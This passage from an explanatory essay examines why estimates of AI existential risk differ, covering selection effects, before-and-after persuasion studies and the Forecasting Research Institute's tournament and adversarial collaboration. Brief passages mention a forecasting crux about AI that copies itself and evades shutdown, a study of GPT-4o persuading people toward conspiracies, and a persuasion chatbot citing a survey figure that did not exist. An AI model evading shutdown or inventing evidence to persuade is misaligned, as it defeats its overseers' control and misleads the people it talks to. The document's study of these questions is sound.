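The MIRI employee also argued that the stronger pressures push estimates down. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk, the public treats them as the experts, and they have financial and social reasons to believe that their work is safe. MIRI itself began with the aim of speeding up AI and changed course when its founder concluded that AI was dangerous. Its first large donor, Peter Thiel, later withdrew his support because he found the institute too gloomy. This history is good evidence that MIRI did not adopt its views for money, but it doesn't answer Sempere, because his argument doesn't depend on bad motives. When the employee pointed to a published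 list of reasons to worry less, Sempere replied that the problem lay with the group as a whole, not with any individual's honesty.

Some arguments for high estimates also go unpublished. Explaining why a lethal AI would be easier to build than people think may help others build one, and some people in the alignment community say they would keep such an explanation to themselves. Outsiders can't know how many of these arguments exist or whether they are good, so this is a reason for uncertainty more than for a higher estimate.

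### Selection among superforecasters

Selection may also partly explain the low estimates. In online discussions of the Forecasting Research Institute's results, critics suggested that only people who already thought the risk considerable would become AI safety researchers. Others replied that a forecaster who came to the same conclusion might well have left general forecasting to work on AI safety. The remaining superforecasters would then be those who had looked at the question and were not alarmed, or who had never looked at it closely.

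Losing the most worried superforecasters would lower the group's median, but probably not by much. If the most worried tenth had left, the new median would be the old 45th percentile. Selection is likely to be stronger among the specialists, because concern about AI is almost a condition of their job. Most superforecasters work on many other subjects and would have no reason to leave over one question.

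Selecting forecasters by their tournament scores may still favour people who expect little to change. Most tournament questions resolve within a few years, and dramatic changes usually don't happen in that time, so these people tend to score well. They have had no chance to test that expectation on a question like AI risk.

Some participants in the same discussions said that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. But AI companies profit if people think it is low, so people can point to incentives to discredit whichever side they already doubt.

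### Risks that are hard to analyse

Selection also affects which risks people worry about. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He suggested that when someone first hears of a possible threat to humanity, it can be reasonable to give it roughly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by default. If they can then study it properly, they should expect to end up less worried in about nine cases out of ten.

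Suppose researchers start with eleven such risks at 10% each and can analyse only ten of them. Nine might fall to 1% and one rise to 91%, which keeps the average of the ten at 10%. The eleventh stays at 10% and becomes the second most worrying risk on the list, although it would probably have fallen too if anyone had been able to analyse it.

Climate researchers can draw on tested models and records of past temperature changes. When Garfinkel wrote, the case for AI risk relied on loose analogies, abstract arguments, the single example of human evolution, and experiments on systems such as programs that play video games. He did not think worrying about it was irrational, because people could suspect that a clearer view would reassure them and still be right to worry until they had one.

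Weak evidence also leaves people close to their initial estimates. Garfinkel noticed that some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though they started near 50% and needed evidence to go lower. He and others start with a low probability and wait for evidence to raise it. People who start high are probably much more likely to join the alignment community.

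## What happens to estimates when people are shown the arguments?

Estimates usually rise, but not by much. In three studies, people estimated the probability of AI catastrophe just before and just after they were shown arguments for the risk, and the average rise was between one and seven percentage points. Counterarguments could reverse the rise. Questioning the same people twice avoids the main weakness of comparing newcomers with veterans, but none of the studies had a proper comparison group or a later follow-up.

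### An evening at Harvard

The fullest record comes from a public book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

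Audience members anonymously estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the question set no date by which the outcome had to occur. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

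About 180 people attended the event; 129 answered beforehand, 113 answered afterwards, and 89 did both. Among those 89, the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 chose the same range again. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,600 times. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which is evidence that the audience moved upwards, not that AI is dangerous. To justify the rise, the event would have had to supply evidence of catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

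People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. The −4 comes from two of the ten self-described experts, so it is very weak evidence about experts in general.

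We would expect this pattern if people were learning from the arguments, since people learn little from an argument they already know. But people without a settled view are also the easiest to sway with a confident manner, and the most likely to follow the people around them. The measurement is also a problem, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just been surprised by the talk might well decide that they had known little beforehand.

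Before the event, familiarity did not predict people's estimates. This is some evidence against the view that the arguments raise estimates permanently. If they did, people who had read a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than the rest. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25), so a single evening had moved newcomers above the level where better-read people had settled. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps newcomers who attend an event about a book with that title are already unusually worried, which would hide a real effect of reading.

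The audience had chosen to come, and 93% of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group at an unrelated talk, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer just because they were asked twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after a talk arguing for them, and that anonymity only partly removes that pressure. Soares also had an obvious interest in finding that his talk had worked.

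Missing answers are less of a worry here than in the EA Survey. Forty people answered only before the event, and some of them may have been unimpressed. But among the 89 who answered both times, 23 more people moved up than down. To cancel that difference, more than half of the forty would have had to move down, which is hard to believe when only 6 of the 89 did.

### Does rising confidence show that people learned something?

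Kestin and Soares also asked people to rate their confidence in their estimates from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares treat this as more evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs.

The rise in confidence is weak evidence that people updated on the evidence they heard. It fits about equally well with people simply trusting the speaker, or sincerely coming to agree because those around them did. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those who had known only a little, and an hour is not long enough to hear most of the objections to a claim of this size. Someone who listened carefully might well have raised their estimate but become less sure of it, after learning how many unsettled questions it depends on.

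### One argument at a time

AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans from the general public, in four rounds, for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. AI Impacts describes the exercise as casual and warns that nobody checked the data carefully for errors.

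In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by roughly 1.3 points from about 24%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which is close to no evidence. If the texts had no effect and people's second answers only varied at random, a gap this large between the number who moved up and the number who moved down, in either direction, would still appear about one time in fourteen.

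An earlier, much smaller round had the opposite result. It listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. One reader suspected that people had reacted to the mere existence of objections, and suggested printing a reply to each. That might reverse the result again, in which case the poll would mostly be measuring the effect of which side came last.

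In a June 2023 debate before a Canadian audience, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand. Although 92% had said that they might change their minds, the vote moved only slightly towards LeCun and Mitchell. Even that shift is uncertain, because the voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email, which some may not have done. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record changes in people's probability estimates that leave them on the same side, such as a drop from 40% to 10%.

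The largest rise in a stated probability comes from a study that showed people no counterarguments. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys in 2023, each with 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading a news article or watching a video about that danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and videos raised it more than articles did.

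The Georgiadis study had no control group. Anyone who watches a video about AI wiping out humanity and then sees the same question about that risk can guess which answer the researchers hope for. That may partly explain why the rise was about five times as large as in the AI Impacts poll, although the materials were also quite different.

### Experiments with random assignment

If researchers decide at random who reads what, people who read something neutral can show how much of the change comes from answering the same questions twice. Field did this with AI experts, who each read one of four passages:

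- Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about alignment
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of where AI may soon lead
- an article from the magazine WIRED about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence and served as the baseline

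The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading the passages. One statement was that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The experts became very slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

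The experiment was probably too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 of the 111 experts reached the later questions, about 22 per passage. On a rough calculation, comparing groups that size would reliably reveal only differences of about half a point or more on the five-point scale. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and many of the experts must have seen similar arguments before.

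Some experts did judge the reasoning. When Field asked what was implausible about their passage, one complained that it naively extended a line on a graph, and another compared it to old claims that computers would match the brain once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. But people asked for faults will find some, so these comments don't show that better reasoning would have changed their estimates.

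A much larger study did find an effect, though probably one too small for Field to have detected. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments. They randomly assigned people to see five news headlines with short introductions, on AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw nothing. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a 1-to-5 scale.

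These ratings are not probabilities. The question asked how likely AI was to cause the harm "or be capable of causing" it, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that it mixed up likelihood with impact. When they used a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31, but the rise was no longer significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In one experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18, so some of the effect may be general unease about AI.

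Headlines like these give hardly any reasons for their claims. If they can raise people's ratings, a small rise after a talk or an article need not come from its reasoning. People may simply be deferring to a credible-looking source that takes the danger seriously.

### Do better arguments move people more?

AI Impacts included a dummy among the eleven texts in its poll. It introduced all eleven as arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the dummy was only a claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated the dummy third most compelling. Every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so none of the real arguments scored much higher.

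The changes in people's estimates make slightly more sense than their ratings. The music text came third from the bottom at raising estimates, and the other texts that the researchers considered weak also did badly. Texts about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates the most, ahead of texts about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with their own goals. But only about 45 people can have read each text, so chance could easily have changed the ranking. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

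When people say an argument persuaded them, this is poor evidence that it changed their estimate. Several projects have relied on such statements. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts about AI risk and then asked how it had affected their concern. The reading and questions together took about three minutes. He reports that 79% became more concerned and 2% less, and concludes that influencing public opinion on the subject is highly tractable.

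Wilson's answer options included three degrees of increased concern but only one of decreased concern, and a fifth of his participants were friends and family. In AI Impacts' main round, where people had to state a probability twice, only 20% raised it. Concern differs from probability, but many of Wilson's readers would presumably have given the same probability before and after reading.

The two projects also got different results from citing experts. A text on experts' concerns came second of four in Wilson's study, while in the AI Impacts poll the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the AI Impacts results noticed a likely reason. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, but respondents' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Anyone who started above 5% and deferred to the experts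 would therefore have lowered their estimate, even if learning that experts worry at all made them more concerned.

Tone also affects people's answers. A randomised Oxford experiment assigned 1,200 Americans to read an article only about the dangers of AI, a more hopeful article, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles described rapidly advancing systems that might escape control or fall into the wrong hands. The dangers-only article raised people's ratings of the risk the most, although readers found it less credible. After reading it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

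Arguments can move people as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory. With its safeguards removed, the model was as effective at strengthening belief in the theory as at weakening it, and people rated the version that promoted the theory more favourably. The standard model produced very similar results. But when the researchers instructed it to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. It seems somewhat easier to persuade people of the truth than of a falsehood when the persuader can't invent facts.

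These results bear on a chatbot that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone, which its creator presented in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025). Twenty-four people had rated its replies, with a median of 5 on a scale that ended at "Completely changed my mind", though MikhailSamin accepts that people who bother to leave a rating may be unrepresentative. One reader asked whether the same technique could turn people against vaccines. MikhailSamin replied that the technique depends on being right, but worried that someone could adapt the chatbot's instructions to argue for anything. Another reader caught the chatbot citing a survey figure that did not exist. Given the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot's success with users is hardly a sign that it is right if it sometimes makes up its evidence.

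### How soft the numbers are

Many people asked about human extinction have never had a number in mind, so they make one up, and the form of the question affects the number they choose. In the AI Impacts polls, people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thinks that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

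The ranges in the Harvard survey had a similar drawback. The survey would have counted a rise from 59% to 61% as 20 points because it crossed into the next range. It would have missed a sceptic's drop from 4% to 0.1% because both estimates fell in the same range.

The most extreme case is Karger and colleagues' experiment with examples of rare events. In their original survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave ten examples, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

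Karger and colleagues changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could be responsible. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which. Some thought people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, while others blamed the many tiny probabilities in the examples. One proposed repeating the experiment with more likely examples, such as rolling a five on a die. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

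Changing the question divided the median for AI by 600,000, whereas the articles and videos in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys multiplied the average odds by 1.6. The surveys still show that something raised people's estimates, because everyone answered the same question before and after, and the rise was consistent. But it would be a mistake to read 13.5% and 20.3% as measurements of a stable belief. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, since many of them have thought about the probabilities before, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If the same change divided their estimates by only 100, a 3% risk would become 0.03%.

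People's other opinions also suggest that they aren't firmly committed to these numbers. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who fully believed that extinction was likely would surely tend to name it, though some voters may think the danger is distant or that politicians can do nothing about it.

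### From one evening to years

People in the alignment community have heard these arguments many times. If every exposure had the same effect as the evening at Harvard, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, about seven exposures would take someone from 5% to 25%. But a second evening would probably have less effect than the first, because the people at Harvard who already knew a lot moved by only 3 points, compared with 12 for those who knew a little. If only arguments mattered, most of the rise should come early, and further years should add little except through new evidence.

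The first rise may not last either. The Existential Risk Observatory had not checked how long the effect lasted when it reported its results, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of the 6.8-point rise persisted, 3.4 points would remain, and repeated exposure would have to make up for the decline before it could raise estimates further.

Introductory AI safety courses come closer to immersion than a talk does, because students discuss the material together for weeks. But no published study seems to have compared students' p(doom) before and after such a course with that of similar people who didn't take it. In an anonymous survey at the end of one university course, students reported that they understood the subject better and were more aware of safety issues, but these answers don't show whether their estimates went up or down. A study with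 control groups is possible, since Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used them when it brought 202 Americans together in October 2025 to discuss proposals for regulating AI, though the participants discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions rather than extinction.

Even a long course would leave out much of what immersion involves. Over several years a person may find friends, a partner and a job among people who expect a catastrophe, and experimenters cannot assign those at random. If social life drives estimates up, even careful studies of talks and articles will underestimate the effect of immersion.

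They may also miss people on whom the arguments have an unusually strong effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI. Messages about existential risk ranked last of six themes, well behind jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people tend to push away warnings of death, and that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to engage with them. If two readers in every hundred went from 5% to 50% and nobody else moved, the average would rise by only 0.9 points, less than the rise in the AI Impacts poll. Those two would be far more likely than the other 98 to join the alignment community, where they could truthfully say that the arguments had changed their minds.

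## Why did months of debate between AI specialists and superforecasters change so little?

A single evening's talk raised its audience's estimates by about six points. But when the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and superforecasters debate for months, in 2022 and again in 2023, the specialists finished far more worried than the superforecasters both times. The most likely explanation is that the two groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence about the future, and that each trusted its own people's judgement more than the other's.

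### The tournament of 2022

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The experts were a broad group that included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks that study existential risk.

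The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again before resubmitting individual forecasts. In the last stage, they could read another team's reasoning and revise their forecasts once more.

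The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. On short-term questions, they could wait for the answers and reward accuracy directly. They could not do this for questions about extinction, so they paid participants for predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. If the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers should be to work out the truth. But if they share a bias, someone who knows about it earns more by including it in the prediction. Participants gave their own estimates of extinction risk separately, and the payments did not reward those estimates for matching the majority or for being right.

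The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The 3% and 12% figures cover only the AI specialists among the 89 experts. The median superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight to reach the specialists' estimate for extinction.

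The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons, biological threats and every other extinction risk in the tournament, although the difference was largest for AI. Some of the gap on AI therefore probably has nothing to do with the alignment community. People may choose to specialize in a risk because they are already worried about it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were years too late, but the groups differed much less on this than on extinction. Such agreement makes a dispute about 2100 harder to settle,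 because if both groups expect much the same events by 2030, what happens by then won't show which of them was right.

Critics thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but even fifty hours spread evenly over its 59 questions is about 50 minutes each. One participant noticed that team discussions tailed off over the months. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before. By contrast, another participant, Peter McCluskey, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people regarded recent AI progress as hype. Immersion may have given him better reasons for his view, but it left him unprepared to argue with people who didn't share it.

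### Eleven against eleven

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed a second project to answer these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Their 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes the project, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

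The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Several of them had strong records in short-term forecasting. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped to recruit the concerned group.

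The two camps argued on a private forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every fortnight, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with an opponent, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. As extra preparation, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this may be the most important century in history, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

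The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The individual forecasts hardly support the impression, given by those medians, that talking drew the two sides slightly closer. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and newspapers were reacting to it. These three account for more than two-thirds of the fall in the group's mean, mostly because one of them went from 60% to 30%. The median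 fell because one person, who was the group's median forecaster both before and after, moved from 25% to 20%, and that person also credited the outside reaction. Only one of the six mentioned the project's own discussions, which had drawn attention to futures where AI takes over without promptly killing everyone.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typo that had made the original figure ten times too small. The group's median rose, but its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

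Some sceptics described deferring to other people. One raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence with somebody and learning how high that person's estimate was. Another mentioned the fears of AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton, and a third doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, adding "Wisdom of the crowds." These changes were small, and of the three, only the sceptic who mentioned Hinton ended with a higher estimate than they started with, at 0.2%.

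Another sceptic, asked how likely the next seven years were to change their forecast, guessed about 50% and said any change would almost certainly be upwards. Anyone who expects to revise a probability upwards on average should revise it now, so the sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, which still left it at only one in ten million.

The sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% after 80 hours of reading and argument corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.2, slightly less than that of the evening at Harvard. Such a small change is strong evidence that long exposure to the case for AI risk does not persuade everyone. But the sceptics were not a typical audience, because they qualified for the project only if they had stayed below 1% in the tournament. They had therefore already heard the arguments once without being won over, and anyone the tournament had persuaded would not have been eligible.

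Opponents in this kind of exercise often fail to convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars in other fields were asked whether such projects had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, about 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had also run new studies together, while the participants in the AI project mostly had only each other's arguments to go on.

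### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the debate changed so little. One was that the participants were unqualified, did not engage for long enough, or misunderstood each other. They called the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion.

Their main evidence is a survey at the end of the project, in which each side listed the other's best arguments. The lists matched fairly well. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants thought alignment was technically difficult, that progress was fast, and that competition would make companies careless.

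Each side's summary of the other's case had revealing omissions, though. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the concerned side's list of arguments began with the claim that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of those arguments left it out. Only one concerned participant had put the point that way in the survey, but others made it during the debate. The concerned side's summary of the sceptics' case had no separate entry for the lack of evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, or for the view that 2100 is too soon. These omissions are important because Rosenberg and colleagues identify AI's likely goals and the speed of its development as two of the main causes of the disagreement.

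"Moderate" therefore seems the better description. The participants knew something of each other's views, but a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. The researchers also compared the lists themselves. A harder test would have been to see whether outsiders could tell real arguments from imitated ones in a mixed list.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

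If the camps disagreed mainly about the next few years, events should bring them together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Most got about ten minutes' thought from each participant, and four got about an hour. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what their probability of catastrophe would be if it happened. Those answers also fix what their estimate should be if it doesn't:

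current estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

These are some of the median answers. Before considering any of the events, the medians for catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
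| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could do all three things outside the laboratory. This question had a middling effect on the pair of opponents the report calls Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found such a model, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they did not,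 Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise of about 22%. With that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. They report 21.48, apparently because they applied a percentage from a logarithmic measure to the gap in percentage points. Either way, one of the best cruxes in the project would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

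Even this small convergence depends on using the compromise probability. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by her own 31.5% probability of the discovery, average to her original 22.9%, as Bayes' rule requires, so she can't expect the result to lower her estimate. An observer who thinks the discovery is less likely than she does can expect her estimate to fall, because she will probably see less go wrong than she expected. Most of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants lowering their estimates if nothing happens, rather than from sceptics raising theirs.

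The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much any question could be expected to change their estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, since that alone would put the current estimate above 0.1%. The project did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together. So the 5% means only that the participants did not expect any one of these events to settle much of the disagreement, and the evidence of the next few years could still be important.

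Participants may also be wrong about how new information would change their estimates. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median answer was that two separate incidents of AIs killing large and growing numbers of people would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a slightly different version of the question, their median was 17%, lower than their initial estimate, presumably because some thought such incidents would provoke a serious response. They also tended to say that new policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because of attention from policymakers.

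Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median member of either camp would not change their estimate of AI risk on learning whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year, the government required testing of AI models, or AI became a partisan issue.

### A broader disaster and a longer wait

The thousand-year question, on which the camps came much closer, covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale in the typical country. That country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022. These were the medians for at least one such outcome happening because of AI:

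| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% that people usually quote for the next thousand years come from subtracting the figures in the last row from 100%. The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.

The first row of the table shows that the broader definition of the outcome matters more than the thousand-year horizon, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to. Looking only at the horizon would suggest that sceptics expect the same disaster later. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Counting a broader set of outcomes by the same date cuts that ratio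 to less than five, and extending the horizon by the remaining nine centuries cuts it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the broader definition accounts for about three-quarters of the narrowing.

Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% came from outcomes that people would survive. Their medians for low well-being were 4% from humans misusing AI and 2.5% from AI doing harm without human direction. They put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 at about 0.02%, while the concerned group's median was 12%. So sceptics who put the risk of something terrible at 30% were mostly predicting something other than the extinction that the concerned group feared.

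The disagreement remained when the question allowed for survivors. The median estimates were still 32% and 1% for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100.

The two camps also disagreed about timing. Both expected very capable AI by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays while companies and governments adopted the technology. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned group.

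### Different ideas of good evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of these arguments stemmed from disagreements that had little to do with AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would continue to live safely beside something much more intelligent, given that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

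A concerned participant, identified in the report as Teshi, described how this difference affects the arithmetic. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent uncertainties, each with a 50% chance of turning out well. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% if it requires all five to turn out badly, but about 97% if survival requires all five to turn out well. Two people could agree on all five probabilities and still be as far apart as the two camps, because they disagree about whether catastrophe requires five bad outcomes or only one.

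The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general and wanted to see AI systems behaving dangerously. In comments on the institute's summary, one reader asked whether concerned people rely on such arguments for every subject or only for AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. That explains why the two sides argue differently, but as a third reader said, it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

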